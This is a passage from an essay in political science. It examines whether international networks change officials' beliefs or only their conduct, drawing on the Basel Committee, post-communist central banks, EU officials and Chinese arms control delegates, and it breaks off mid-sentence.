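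Hugo Coljé of the Dutch central bank brought a paper on consolidation to the Committee in October 1977. The Dutch and the Americans already favoured the idea, while the Japanese had only begun to consider it. Within a year most members agreed it was desirable and argued mainly over technical details. The Swedish delegate, Danielsson, then said he could not convince his colleagues in Stockholm, so he supported sending a report to the central bank governors to strengthen the case. The governors endorsed it in December 1978.

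Danielsson was using his peers to put pressure on his own institution. The Committee's first chairman, George Blunden, had said in 1975 that it was "perfectly legitimate" for members to cite its decisions when arguing with their banks. An official may therefore value a network because it helps her get what she already wanted. In that case, the network helped bring about her country's new rule without changing her views or conduct.

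In the early 1980s, national practice on consolidation still varied. The United States and the Netherlands had adopted it early, and France permitted it without requiring it. Germany had no law on it, so it relied on a gentlemen's agreement with its banks. Some Swiss banks resisted because consolidation revealed how little capital they had.

Membership did not make governments agree on harder questions either. In 1984 Paul Volcker, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, got the Committee a mandate to bring capital rules closer together, and Japan, France and Germany opposed the effort. Germany did so despite its long acquaintance with the other members. One of its delegates, Manfred Schneider, attended from 1975 to 1990 and also chaired the European supervisors' own group. The Committee reached agreement in 1988, after considerable pressure from the central bank governors.

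### How an epistemic community differs

Political scientists often describe groups like this as epistemic communities. Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, defined one as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
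- beliefs about what causes the problems in their field
- tests for deciding whether a claim about the field is valid
- a common policy project, which they think will improve human welfare.

Haas argues that experts gain influence when ministers are uncertain. Ministers who do not understand a problem such as the thinning of the ozone layer ask experts what is happening and what would help. The answers shape what the ministers take their country's interests to be. If experts in several countries give the same answers, the countries' policies become more alike. Experts who get posts in ministries and international secretariats can make this influence last.

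Experts in an epistemic community change policy by informing somebody else, whereas in a peer community the pressure falls on the members. An epistemic community need not contain officials or even cross a border. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) describes an American one that developed the theory of nuclear arms control. A peer community does not require shared beliefs about causes. The supervisor who thinks 8 percent is enough but adopts 10 percent to look serious does not share her colleagues' beliefs, though she does share their idea of how a good supervisor behaves.

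Bank regulators seem to have been a borderline case of an epistemic community from the start. Haas's volume included a study of them by Ethan Kapstein, which Haas said showed factors that distinguished them from the epistemic communities in other chapters. The 1984 split over capital rules also suggests that they were different.

The two kinds of group should also respond differently to evidence against their beliefs. Experts held together by shared tests of evidence should revise a belief that fails those tests, while officials held together by mutual respect may keep it until someone they admire gives it up. Research on epistemic communities does not show how often either happens. Cross (2013) found in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most of this research had concentrated on groups of scientists and on single cases.

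### Central bankers after communism

The central bankers of the 1990s were both an epistemic community and a peer community. They believed that a central bank's main job was to keep prices stable and that it could do this best if politicians could not give it orders. They spoke English and the language of academic economics, and they met regularly through the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee. In *How Central Banks Changed the World*, an extract from her book *Priests of Prosperity* (2016), the political scientist Juliet Johnson argues that this community deliberately remade the central banks of the former communist countries. Her argument draws on more than 160 interviews in 17 countries, most of them conducted between 2000 and 2014.

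Under communism these banks had kept accounts and supplied money to the government and state firms. After 1989 they suddenly had to control inflation, run payment systems and oversee new commercial banks. Many of their staff had just left university or knew only the planned economy, so in Johnston's terms whole institutions consisted of newcomers. Ulan Sarbanov became governor of Kyrgyzstan's central bank in his early thirties, about five years into his career.

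Western central banks sent staff to teach officials at the new central banks. According to the IMF (1994), 23 central banks agreed, at the request of the Group of Seven large, rich democracies, to help the IMF advise the Baltic states, Russia and other former Soviet countries from 1992. Officials also took courses at the Joint Vienna Institute, a training centre that now has more than 56,000 alumni, according to its *JVI Program 2026*. The visiting advisers taught techniques, introduced their students to colleagues abroad and tried to persuade them of the community's principles.

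The laws changed before most of this training could have had much effect. In *Informed Consent or Inappropriate Bondage*, Johnson reports that by the mid-1990s every post-communist government had passed laws giving its central bank significant independence. About a third had made their central banks more independent than Germany's Bundesbank. IMF loan conditions cannot explain this, because only Hungary and Bulgaria had signed loan agreements before passing their first such laws, and most countries had not yet applied to join the Fund. Johnson thinks governments copied an approved model because they were unsure what to do and wanted others to treat them as proper modern states. That is close to acculturation, although many governments also had a material inducement, since they hoped, even if wrongly, that the laws would attract investment.

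Training seems to have done more to change the central bankers themselves. In an earlier paper on 19 countries, Johnson concluded that training and technical assistance were the main reason central banks' economic ideas, techniques and internal organisation converged. According to the citation for the ASEEES *Ed A Hewett Book Prize* (2017), the IMF and others also pushed for reforms of privatisation, farming and pensions in the same countries, but the results were far less uniform. This comparison supports Johnson's case because the countries and much of the outside pressure were the same. But it does not isolate the effect of the peer community, because a central bank is a single organisation with a ready-made law to copy, while farm reform involves millions of people.

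A better comparison is between monetary policy and banking supervision, both of which Western central bankers taught. The teachers agreed about what good work was in monetary policy, and their students largely adopted their principles. But they disagreed about how central banks should oversee commercial banks, or whether they should do so at all, and Johnson found their help with supervision inconsistent, inadequate and badly coordinated. They also cared less about supervision, so the lack of agreement may not be the whole explanation. Still, the comparison is some of the best evidence that a community needs agreed standards before it can pass them on.

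Russia's central bank was harder to change. Johnson (1997), in *Path-Dependent Independence*, points out that it kept its staff, objectives and technical capabilities from the Soviet period, so even formal autonomy could not make it adopt new goals immediately. It also faced powerful politicians, including deputy prime ministers, who wanted to use central bank credit to keep factories producing (*The IMF and Russia in the 1990s*, 2006).

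Elsewhere, too, the new norms had weak support outside the central banks. Johnson surveyed 86 Hungarian, 33 Czech and 66 Kyrgyz central bankers in 2000 and 2001. The typical respondent in each country was neutral on whether politicians in power and the public supported their work. Kyrgyz respondents tended to disagree that commercial bankers did. The survey measured only the central bankers' perceptions, but events soon confirmed them.

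In October 1997 the Slovak government, angry about high interest rates, proposed to double the amount of government debt that the central bank could buy and to add two members to its board. Parliament approved the bill at first reading on 12 November. The next day an IMF mission published a report that strongly criticised the bill. The central bank's governor read long passages to parliament and warned that rating agencies would also react badly. Two small coalition parties became afraid to back the bill, and it failed. In 2000 the Czech parliament went further and passed a law curbing its central bank over the president's veto. The Constitutional Court struck down part of the law, and parliament repealed the rest in 2002 under pressure from the European Union, which the country wanted to join.

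In both countries, foreign colleagues had helped shape central bankers who would resist their governments. But these central bankers were protected mostly by the prospect that their country would lose loans, investment or EU membership, and in the Czech case partly by the constitution. The politicians had not joined the peer community and did not need its respect. Epstein and Johnson (2010) note that many governments in the region that had readily adopted central bank independence were later reluctant to adopt the euro.

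The training continues, though officials now have a choice of peers. In June 2025, 21 senior central bankers from nine countries in the Caucasus, Central Asia and Mongolia met in Vienna for the tenth workshop of its kind, according to the Joint Vienna Institute's *The 2025 High-Level Peer-to-Peer Workshop for Central Bankers* (2025). The Bank of Russia lists seminars and round tables for 2026 that the Russian, Kyrgyz, Kazakh, Armenian and Tajik central banks host for one another. These meetings don't show which group's opinion a Kyrgyz central banker values more.

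### Careers as a rival explanation

Central bankers may favour low inflation because their future employers do. The political scientist Christopher Adolph argued in *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013) that careers shape monetary policy because central bankers absorb the outlook of the places where they have worked and try to please those who may hire them next. He found lower inflation where central bankers had come from private finance than where they had spent their working lives in the bureaucracy. Private banks generally like low inflation because it protects the value of the loans they have made.

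This is a serious alternative because it explains why different countries adopt similar policies even when their officials never meet. Two central bank governors who came from commercial banks may agree before they are introduced. Governments also choose their governors, so a country that wants low inflation can appoint a banker. Agreement among governors is then partly a selection effect.

Careers explain less about the early Basel Committee. Drach found private-sector experience in 13 of the 50 biographies. Four of the seven Americans he could trace had worked in the private sector, compared with one of the seven French delegates. John Heimann, for example, spent about 20 years in finance before he became a senior US regulator, and later worked for Merrill Lynch. Yet the United States favoured consolidation early and pressed for common capital rules, which France opposed. This is the opposite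 of what we would expect if ties to banks made supervisors lenient. But the sample is tiny, and American banks had their own reason to want foreign competitors under the same rules, so the evidence only counts against the simplest version of the career theory.

Jobs in international organisations are harder to separate from standing among peers. Josef Tošovský, governor of the Czech central bank, resigned in November 2000 to head an institute at the Bank for International Settlements. His bank had fought the government over the bank's independence. He may have defended that independence with a future job in mind, or he may equally have believed in it and got the post because colleagues respected him for defending it. Such posts are few, and most of the Basel members in Drach's sample spent much of their careers at home, so hopes of a job abroad can hardly explain everyone's conduct.

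### When the shared belief is wrong

None of the six conditions requires a community's beliefs to be true. For example, the case for central bank independence was weaker than the people teaching it suggested. Johnson's review of the research found that independence was associated with lower inflation in rich democracies, but in post-communist countries only after extensive economic liberalisation, if at all. Independence also did not seem to reduce the jobs and output lost in bringing inflation down. Yet some of the new central bankers learned such a simplified version of the doctrine that they refused to cooperate with their finance ministries, and the two sides' policies worked against each other.

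Neglecting banking supervision did more harm. Financial crises in 1997–98 and 2007–08 exposed badly regulated banks in many countries, including some that had taught others how to supervise banks. The second crisis also damaged the reputation of regulators' networks. Ahdieh (2015) writes in *Coordination and Conflict* that the networks did little to prevent or respond to the crisis, although it involved exactly the kinds of risk they existed to control. He also found that mentions of such networks in law journals peaked in 2010 and then declined steadily.

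A network may fail because it lacks power, so the crisis alone does not show that its members were thinking alike. The evidence is more direct for the IMF. In 2011 its Independent Evaluation Office named groupthink as one of the main reasons the Fund's staff had given so little warning, meaning the tendency of a close-knit, similar group to consider problems within one framework and not question the basic assumptions. The staff were mostly economists with similar training who thought a major crisis in the rich countries unlikely, and the Fund's culture did little to encourage dissent. Although the IMF is an organisation with its own hierarchy rather than a network of national officials, part of its problem was shared training and agreed standards, which also help hold a peer community together. A single dissenter greatly weakened conformity in Asch's experiments, but a community that admits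 only people who already agree is unlikely to contain one.

Many scholars think the trouble at Basel was instead that large banks had too much influence over the rules. If they are right, supervisors may have been earning one another's respect by applying standards that suited the banks. *When Banks Lobby* (2017) reports that the literature generally sees the banks as too influential, but it questions part of that view. The article examines who wrote to the Committee between 2010 and 2014, when it was negotiating the new standards known as Basel III. The dataset covers more than 33,000 banks, but only 143 banks and similar firms, mostly rich and internationally active, took part in the consultations. Banks that faced stricter rules at home were more likely to write, but those with the most to lose from tighter international rules were not. The article concludes that banks were lobbying to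 put foreign competitors under equally strict rules, not to loosen the rules.

The numbers support the claim that a few big banks dominated the correspondence. They are weaker evidence of what those banks wanted, because the analysis infers this from which banks wrote, and a bank under strict rules at home may still ask Basel for lighter ones. The analysis also leaves out banking associations, which were a large share of the respondents, and cannot account for private conversations.

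The Basel Committee did change course after the 2008 financial crisis. Basel III raised the minimum capital ratio, narrowed what banks could count as capital, introduced minimum holdings of assets that banks can sell quickly, and added a surcharge for the largest banks. The Committee had also taken up capital rules in earnest only after the international debt crisis of 1982. Both changes came after a crisis and the political pressure that followed it. They show that supervisors can learn from failure, but not that their discussions alone would have corrected the error. Monetary policy changed less. Johnson, Arel-Bundock and Portniaguine (2019), cited in Masternak's *Are Central Banks Democratically Legitimate* (2025), found that central bankers' ideas about monetary policy from before the 2008 crisis had stayed relatively intact.

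## Do officials' beliefs change or only their behaviour?

The histories of the Basel Committee and the post-communist central banks show what groups of officials did, but rarely what individual members believed before they joined. The best measurements of belief come from the European Union, where researchers have questioned hundreds of officials about their views. Some of these officials work for the European Commission, the EU's executive, which drafts its laws. Others are national civil servants and diplomats who take instructions from home and negotiate in the Council, where the member states' governments decide on those laws.

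### Learning a role and accepting a norm

The political scientist Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, distinguished three ways an institution may get people to follow its norms. In strategic calculation, people follow a norm for a material or social reward. In role playing, they do what the group expects of somebody in their position, without weighing it up. In normative suasion, they become convinced that the norm is right.

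*Playing the Brussels game* (Juncos and Pomorska, 2006) distinguishes three kinds of official by how each would explain following the group's rules. A strategic official would say she needs a good reputation in the group to get what her government wants. A role player would say she doesn't really know, but everybody does it. An official who has come to believe in the rules would say that following them is the right thing to do.

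Checkel called the result of role playing Type I internalization and the result of suasion Type II. In both, the official has stopped calculating what she gains by conforming. A Type I norm leaves her earlier values in place and depends on her staying in the group, while a Type II norm replaces those values. Persuasion produces Type II internalization. Acculturation fits the scheme less neatly, because it covers both role playing and strategic calculation where the reward is only the group's approval.

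### Why years of service are a poor measure

Most early researchers looked for change by comparing officials who had served for different lengths of time. If veterans support an institution's norms more than newcomers do, working there may have changed them, but the same gap can arise if less supportive officials are more likely to leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organisation hires 100 people and rates their support for its mission on a five-point scale. Half score 5 and half score 3, so the average is 4. Over the next ten years, 40 of the 50 who scored 3 leave because they dislike the work, and everyone else stays. The average among the remaining 60 is about 4.7, although nobody's views have changed.

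Veterans also joined in a different period. *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (Hooghe 2005) quotes an older Dutch official in the Commission, a self-described "child of the war" who belonged to a generation determined to prevent another one. Somebody who applied in the 1990s may just have wanted an interesting career. A survey that finds veterans more pro-European might be measuring this difference between generations.

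Selection can hide a real change as well. If recruits twenty years ago started at 3 and moved to 4, while today's recruits start at 4, a survey will find no difference between the two groups.

The better design follows the same people over time. Beyers, in *Multiple Embeddedness and Socialization in Europe*, describes an ideal version: researchers would interview officials before they join an organisation, while they work there, and after they leave. Researchers would also need a comparison group that never joined, because opinion at home changes too. International organisations seldom make such access easy, and none of the studies discussed here fully achieved this design.

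### Commission staff

Hooghe treated the European Commission as a crucial case because, if any international body changes the people who work for it, the Commission should. It largely chooses and promotes its own staff, its rules forbid them to take instructions from any government, and it has a clear mission to pursue the common European interest.

She surveyed the Commission's most senior permanent officials twice, and 105 of 204 replied in 1996 and 93 of 230 in 2002. Two of her questions were about whether the member states or the EU's own institutions should be the pillars of European government. She combined the answers into a seven-point scale of support for supranationalism, the principle that common institutions should be able to bind national governments.

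Top Commission officials were somewhat more pro-European than national elites or the public. Across thirteen policies, their average support for EU-level decisions was 65 percent, compared with 56 percent among national elites and 53 percent among the public. But length of service explained little of their support for supranationalism. Each extra year in the Commission went with an increase of 0.014 points, a rate at which Hooghe's neutral official would take 71 years to move one point and become mildly supranationalist. The estimate was no larger than its standard error, so the true figure could be zero. Even at about 0.04 points a year, the top of the range that fits comfortably with the data, moving one point would take 24 years.

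National background mattered far more. All else being equal, an official from a very centralised country would score about 3.8 and one from a very federal country about 5.7. People who grew up in Belgium or Germany were already used to dividing power between levels of government. Years in a national civil service seemed to reduce support, although that estimate was uncertain.

Among the 78 officials who had joined before they turned 30, however, each year of service went with an increase of 0.077 points, or one point in 13 years. This fits the idea that people with few settled views are easier to influence. But the estimate is imprecise, compatible with one point in anything from about 7 to 70 years, and the objections about length of service apply here too. Those who had joined young and served longest had also joined earliest, and they were the ones who had stayed and won promotion. Departures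 were common enough to matter, since more than half of the people Hooghe interviewed in 1996 had left the Commission by September 2001.

Hooghe found no support for the separate idea that newcomers of any age are easier to influence than veterans. Officials did not change faster in their first years than later, and recently appointed ones told her they were mainly trying to understand how the place worked.

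She also looked for selection directly. When she asked officials why they had joined, only about a quarter mentioned European integration as an ideal, while 39 percent mentioned their careers. Officials promoted by Jacques Delors, a strongly pro-European president, were not significantly more supranationalist than the rest. These results suggest that self-selection was modest, although people may not accurately remember why they took a job decades ago.

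Self-interest was more visible on questions about jobs. One Commission norm is that staff should be independent of national influence, which affects whether senior posts are filled by merit or by nationality. In 1996, measures of career interest explained officials' views on this norm much better than their past experience did. Past experience better explained their views on supranationalism, which had no clear effect on anyone's career.

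In *Do International Institutions Matter?*, Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues came closer to the better design. They used two surveys of the Commission's policy staff, one from 2008 with 1,901 replies (a response rate of 13.6 percent) and one from 2014 with 2,209 (20.8 percent). Because the surveys were anonymous, the researchers looked for people who had answered both by matching replies exactly on age, gender, nationality, education, department and year of entry. They found 165 such people, none with more than one match.

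The measure was again support for a stronger EU. Staff said how far they agreed that the Commission's political leadership should become the government of the EU and, separately, that the member states should be the central players. The researchers averaged the two answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where a higher score meant a more pro-European position.

Most respondents' views had barely changed in six years. The overall shift was towards the EU but very small, about 0.08 points based on the published averages. This is not surprising, because the typical respondent had already worked there for more than ten years, so any rapid change after joining would have happened before the first survey.

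Murdoch and colleagues used reorganizations to test whether daily work among the same colleagues gradually makes people more pro-European. If so, a sudden disruption should interrupt the process. In 2010 and 2011 the Commission's leadership restructured several departments, for instance by splitting energy from transport, and climate policy from the environment. Ordinary staff had little say, and many in the divided departments considered the splits hostile. Comparing how disrupted and undisturbed staff changed also removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the financial crisis.

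Staff in undisturbed departments moved 0.161 points towards the EU, while those in restructured departments moved 0.163 points away from it. The difference of 0.324 points was statistically significant and moderate in size, at about 35 percent of a standard deviation of the changes in the sample. Routine changes of senior managers, which staff expected, made no significant difference.

The effect was larger among women (0.622) than men (0.195), and larger among people who joined after 30 (0.408) than among those who joined younger (0.187). Murdoch and colleagues suggest that women pay more attention to their social surroundings at work, and that people who joined young had more fixed views. I would not put much weight on either difference.

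The matched sample contained only about 40 women, and perhaps ten of them worked in restructured departments. Based on a rough calculation from the published figures, the difference between women and men is 0.43 with a standard error of about 0.36, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference between early and late joiners is even less certain.

The main result also has another possible explanation. One of the two statements was about whether the Commission's leaders should govern Europe, and those leaders had just broken up these people's departments. Some staff may have been annoyed with their employer rather than affected by the loss of colleagues who had been making them more pro-European. Murdoch and colleagues note that unhappy staff may have been more likely to answer the second survey, which would exaggerate the effect. They also accept that their data cannot show full internalization.

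The study is good evidence that events inside an institution can shift its staff's stated values. It is weaker evidence that colleagues cause the shift, and it does not separate persuasion from acculturation.

### National delegates

Officials who negotiate in the Council are in a different position because their home ministries pay, instruct and promote them. Beyers studied officials from 89 of the Council's working groups, where national officials go through draft laws before ministers see them. He compared full-timers, such as diplomats posted to Brussels, with part-timers from Belgian ministries who attended occasionally alongside their domestic work.

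The part-timers and full-timers had spent similar numbers of years in EU work, but the full-timers' groups met much more often. Only 29 percent of the Belgian part-timers belonged to groups that met more than once a month, compared with 70 percent of the Belgian full-timers and 87 percent of those from other countries. If contact with foreign colleagues makes officials more European, the full-timers should be more European than the part-timers.

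Beyers asked officials to rate nine statements about how a delegate ought to behave on a scale from 1 to 6. Five described a supranational role, such as looking for common objectives, and four described an intergovernmental one, such as defending the national position. An official could score highly on both roles.

Officials who were more heavily involved did not see their role as more supranational. If anything, the lightly involved officials were more likely to combine the two roles. In the version published in 2005, Beyers concludes that domestic factors, rather than conditions in Brussels, favoured supranational views.

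Recruitment could have distorted this comparison in either direction. Among Belgian part-timers, 72 percent gave reasons for doing EU work that were unrelated to interest or merit, such as that nobody else wanted the job, compared with half of Belgian full-timers. Keener people therefore seem to have taken the full-time posts, which should have made contact look more effective than it was. But the Belgian full-timers also had closer ties to political parties and ministers' private offices. Governments may have chosen them as reliable defenders of national positions, which would have made contact look less effective. The result counts against a large effect of contact, but some officials may still have changed.

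Lewis (2005), in *The Janus Face of Brussels*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the most senior delegates. The member states' ambassadors to the EU and their deputies meet every week in the Committee of Permanent Representatives (Coreper) to settle what they can before the ministers meet. They serve for an average of about five years and do not let experts from their capitals into the room. Lewis conducted 118 interviews with members, their staff and other participants in four rounds between 1996 and 2003.

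Lewis found strong unwritten rules. Members try to bring everyone on board even when a majority could outvote the rest, and they drop arguments that fail to convince the others. Newcomers had to learn these rules. "I saw my colleagues as opponents at first," one deputy told him. To check whether members had become cooperative or had always been so, he asked them how their conduct had changed, sought out newcomers and interviewed some people twice. These precautions help, but they still depend largely on members' own accounts.

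His main case is a 1994 law that let EU citizens vote and stand in local elections wherever in the EU they lived. The subject was sensitive because most member states had to amend their constitutions. The law needed unanimous approval, and the governments had set themselves a deadline of 31 December. Nearly half the ambassadors had instructions to seek special treatment.

- Luxembourg asked to require a minimum period of residence, because citizens of other EU countries made up nearly 30 percent of its potential electorate. The others agreed.
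- Denmark wanted to keep its own three-year residence requirement. The others objected that Danes did not have to meet it, so it would treat EU citizens unequally. Denmark eventually gave up the demand.
- France obtained an exception for local offices that help to elect its Senate. It also wanted to cap the share of council seats open to foreigners in some towns, which most ambassadors who spoke opposed, and it dropped this request.
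- Greece and Austria wanted something like Luxembourg's exception. Greece raised the idea informally and let it go. Austria raised it twice in the committee. The first time nobody replied, and the second time the German chairman sharply refused to explain why the answer was no.
- Belgium feared that foreign voters would upset the balance between its language communities in some towns. One ambassador from a large country at first thought the request stupid but came to believe that the problem was real, and Belgium got a limited exception.

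Lewis argues that ordinary bargaining would have led to veto threats and a much weaker law. He interprets Denmark and Greece giving up their demands as role playing. His best evidence of persuasion is the French ambassador, who accepted the Belgian case and the principle of equal treatment, then convinced his own foreign minister to give up the cap on seats. An official who only wanted to fit in could have blamed Paris and kept insisting on the cap.

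Persuasion is plausible, but France had already obtained one of its two exceptions, so giving up the other may have been an ordinary compromise. Denmark and Greece expected to need their colleagues' help on other subjects within weeks. Austria is a poor example of a country choosing not to use its veto, because it had no vote until it joined the EU in January 1995.

Even the harsh treatment of Austria is difficult to interpret. Ambassadors told Lewis that they sometimes asked colleagues to exaggerate their opposition, so that they could report it home and get better instructions. The Swedish delegate Danielsson had used the Basel Committee in a similar way. An observer may therefore mistake staged disapproval that an ambassador welcomed for real social pressure.

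Juncos and Pomorska found that diplomats in the working groups, one level below the ambassadors, acted much more out of calculation. They conducted more than 70 interviews in 2005 and early 2006 with national representatives and EU officials who worked on foreign policy, observed some meetings, and received survey answers from 30 representatives in 12 working groups. These groups had a code of conduct much like the ambassadors'. Members shared information before meetings, avoided using their vetoes and did not reopen what the group had settled. A diplomat with an embarrassing instruction would begin with "according to my instructions", and colleagues understood that the position was not really his own.

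When asked why they followed the code, diplomats mostly cited national interest. A representative who makes impossible demands loses credibility, and colleagues then ignore even his good ideas. One diplomat described giving up minor national interests now to have more influence on important questions later. Juncos and Pomorska conclude that in most cases the diplomats had not internalized the code.

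Some of their material points to a more personal concern. One diplomat, describing presenting an instruction that had no chance, asked, "Why should I make a fool of myself?" He added that people who distance themselves from such instructions protect themselves but not their countries. Diplomats who cared only about the national interest would have no reason to do this. His account is one of the clearest examples in these studies of an official protecting his professional standing even though it does some harm to the government that sent him.

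### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each researcher measured and compared.

| Study | Officials | What was measured | What was compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooghe | Top Commission staff | Support for a stronger EU | Officials with longer and shorter service |
| Murdoch and colleagues | Commission policy staff | Support for a stronger EU | The same people in 2008 and 2014 |
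| Beyers | Delegates in working groups | Ideas of a delegate's proper role | Full-timers and part-timers |
| Lewis | Member states' ambassadors | Conduct in negotiation and reasons for it | Actual conduct and what hard bargaining would predict |
| Juncos and Pomorska | Foreign policy delegates | Reasons for following the group's code | Diplomats' explanations and Checkel's three mechanisms |

Working habits seem to change more readily than political convictions. An ambassador can learn never to push for a vote and still believe as firmly as ever that national governments should run Europe. Lewis himself found no transfer of loyalty. The ambassadors he studied felt responsible both for representing their countries and for reaching agreement. Beyers's questions also allowed for officials holding two roles at once, so the two studies are compatible.

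The settings also differed. Juncos and Pomorska point out that members of the working groups they studied stayed for only two or three years, dealt with a narrower range of subjects and had less freedom from their capitals than the ambassadors. These differences are reasons to expect less internalization, and they involve the same conditions that help a peer community form. But the comparison rests on two studies by different researchers, who may have interpreted similar answers differently.

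That risk is serious because interviews don't reliably distinguish between motives. Diplomats have a professional duty to serve the national interest, so they will naturally explain their conduct in those terms. Ambassadors who are proud of their committee have as much reason to describe it as principled. Like Asch's students, both may also underestimate how often they give way to the group.

Hooghe and Murdoch et al. disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that the average official's views hardly changed over time. Murdoch et al. also found that views shifted in opposite directions in different departments, which the average concealed. Hooghe's comparison between people could not have detected these shifts.

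### What carries over to regulators

A member of the Basel Committee resembles a national delegate more than a Commission official, because she keeps her post at home and answers to her domestic principals. The same is true of European securities regulators who meet to agree on common rules. The Commission controls its officials' salaries and careers, so it should be able to change their beliefs more than a network can, yet even there the changes were small.

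The ambassadors are also a generous comparison because they meet so often. Someone who attends weekly meetings for five years goes to more than 200, while a Basel member goes to about 15. Beyers's part-timers, who combined occasional meetings with a domestic job, are probably the closest match to Basel members. They were at least as ready as the full-timers to combine a European role with a national one, so that outlook may not require frequent contact. They may also have held it before they began attending.

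Regulators' beliefs may change more than those of the officials surveyed. The surveys asked who should govern Europe, and people form views on that question early in life and connect it with their national identity. Few supervisors start out with strong views on how to count a bank's foreign subsidiaries, so their colleagues have less prior conviction to overcome. However, technical rules often have clear costs for particular banks, and Hooghe's results suggest that interests matter more when people can see what they stand to gain or lose.

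A peer norm can influence a country's position for decades even if none of its delegates believe in it. A delegate who follows the norm only while she attends will stop when she leaves, but her successor will face the same colleagues and the same expectations. But the norm is much more fragile if the group stops meeting, if its members change their minds, or if foreign colleagues cannot see the important decisions.

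## Arms control delegates: the case of China

Chinese arms control delegates in the 1980s and 1990s represented a government that distrusted international institutions and was negotiating limits on its own weapons, whereas the officials studied in Brussels worked for governments that had already agreed to make laws together. In *Social States*, Johnston (2007) chose the Chinese delegates as a hard test of whether contact with other countries' officials can lead a country to cooperate even when cooperating does not increase its power. He concluded that this contact had made Chinese officials more willing to accept treaties that restrained China.

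Johnston looked for three processes: mimicking, social influence and persuasion. In mimicking, newcomers copy other members because they do not yet know the rules. In social influence, a form of acculturation, members respond to the group's praise and disapproval. Foot notes in a review that Johnston studied individuals and groups rather than whole states, and that he counted conduct that moved towards a group's norms even if beliefs stayed the same. Johnston drew on more than 120 interviews with Chinese officials and their foreign counterparts, according to a French review by Ambrosetti (2010) that shares the book's title, *Social States*.

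### How China acquired its specialists

When China joined the Conference on Disarmament in 1980, a forum of 40 countries in Geneva that negotiated arms control treaties, it had almost nobody who knew the subject. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002) describes how the Foreign Ministry set up a disarmament division of five officials in 1982. The next year it appointed a special ambassador, Qian Jiadong, who had the trust of senior leaders but no experience of arms control.

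Other agencies soon sent their own people to Geneva. Army intelligence officers began joining the delegation around 1982, and more than twenty served there over the next two decades. Researchers from the defence industry followed in 1983, and nuclear weapons scientists took up arms control research late in the decade. One retired diplomat told Medeiros that his first trip to Geneva was his first chance to meet the Chinese military and defence industry officials who worked on arms control. Meeting in Geneva therefore helped create a professional community inside China.

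American universities and scientific bodies provided much of the other contact with foreigners. Medeiros gives these figures:

| Exchange | Began | Chinese participants |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford University fellowships | Early 1980s | More than 20 by 2000 |
| Talks with the US National Academy of Sciences | 1988 | 8 at the first meeting, 28 at the third in 1992 |
| Arms control conferences in China, held every two years | 1988 | 58 in 1988, 97 in 2000 |
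| Union of Concerned Scientists summer symposium | 1989 | Almost 50 by 2001 |
| Monterey Institute courses for Foreign Ministry staff | 1999 | Four a year |

Many of the first Stanford fellows went home and founded arms control programmes at Chinese institutes. In 1997 the Foreign Ministry turned its disarmament division, which by then had 15 diplomats, into a department of about 40, although it was cutting staff elsewhere.

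Some of these officials spent their whole careers among the same foreign colleagues. Sha Zukang joined the disarmament division in the 1980s and later led China's test-ban negotiators. He told Heilmann (2016), in *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang*, that he had known the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala since his first posting to Sri Lanka in the 1970s. Both later worked in India and then in disarmament, and Sha called Dhanapala "a lifelong friend".

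### Copying other delegations

Johnston's evidence of mimicking comes from the early years in Geneva. As Ambrosetti summarises it, Chinese delegates learned to draft working papers the way other delegations did, and to make technical arguments instead of political speeches. When the negotiations became faster and more complicated, the Foreign Ministry's specialists had the skills to keep up, which helped them take the lead in coordinating policy with the army and the nuclear weapons industry.

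Copying of this kind is weak evidence that the delegates wanted respect, because any new delegation has to learn how to write the papers. But it had a lasting effect on policy-making in Beijing, where a group of officials now had careers that depended on China staying in the negotiations and had a say in what China did in them.

### The test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. When negotiations began in January 1994, the other four recognised nuclear powers had stopped testing. Gill and Medeiros report in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that China's nuclear scientists and military wanted more tests first, arguing that China was "not technically ready" to stop. The United States had tested far more and was spending heavily on keeping its weapons reliable without explosions, so a ban would preserve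 its lead. China asked for an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those used in large engineering works, and resisted agreement on inspections. Both positions would have allowed more tests or at least delayed the ban.

China then tested six times in 25 months, about twice its usual rate. France also resumed testing in September 1995 but finished in January 1996, which left China as the only country still testing. Japan suspended its grants to China after a test in May 1995. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the test site, formally protested. In late 1995 China opposed a United Nations resolution calling for a halt to testing.

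Sha's delegation was meeting those of the other four nuclear powers almost every day, and the five took turns chairing the meetings. In early June 1996 China announced that it would stop testing after one more test. It soon dropped its main objections to the treaty, carried out the last test in July, and signed in September. The government described its decision to stop as partly "a response to the appeal" of countries without nuclear weapons.

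Johnston explains this as social influence. Criticism from non-Western governments was especially hard to dismiss as American hostility, and the diplomats looked for compromises that would end it and protect China's image as a responsible power. Material interests alone do not easily explain China's conduct, because the treaty constrained its weapons programme and brought no obvious gain in relative power. Olson (2012) reports in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* that Johnston also looked for evidence of payments and sanctions. He acknowledged that other governments had offered side payments in some cases, but thought social pressure was the better explanation.

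The Foreign Ministry favoured signing, while most of the military and the weapons laboratories resisted. Gill and Medeiros found that the ministry cited both China's image and its concrete interests. It argued that the ban would discourage other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and that a calmer world would help China's economy. The leaders accepted the ministry's case. Officials who felt foreign disapproval personally could have made these arguments, but so could officials who were just doing a foreign ministry's job.

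### A delegate who got his instructions changed

Sha's account of another negotiation is better evidence of personal feeling. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons, and in 1995 its members had to decide how long to extend it. Sha says he had worked with American officials for almost three years toward an indefinite extension. When he arrived in New York for the conference, he learned that Beijing had decided to support an extension of only 25 years.

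He told Heilmann that the decision shocked him, and that "I owe all those guys an explanation". He set out to reverse it, using three arguments:

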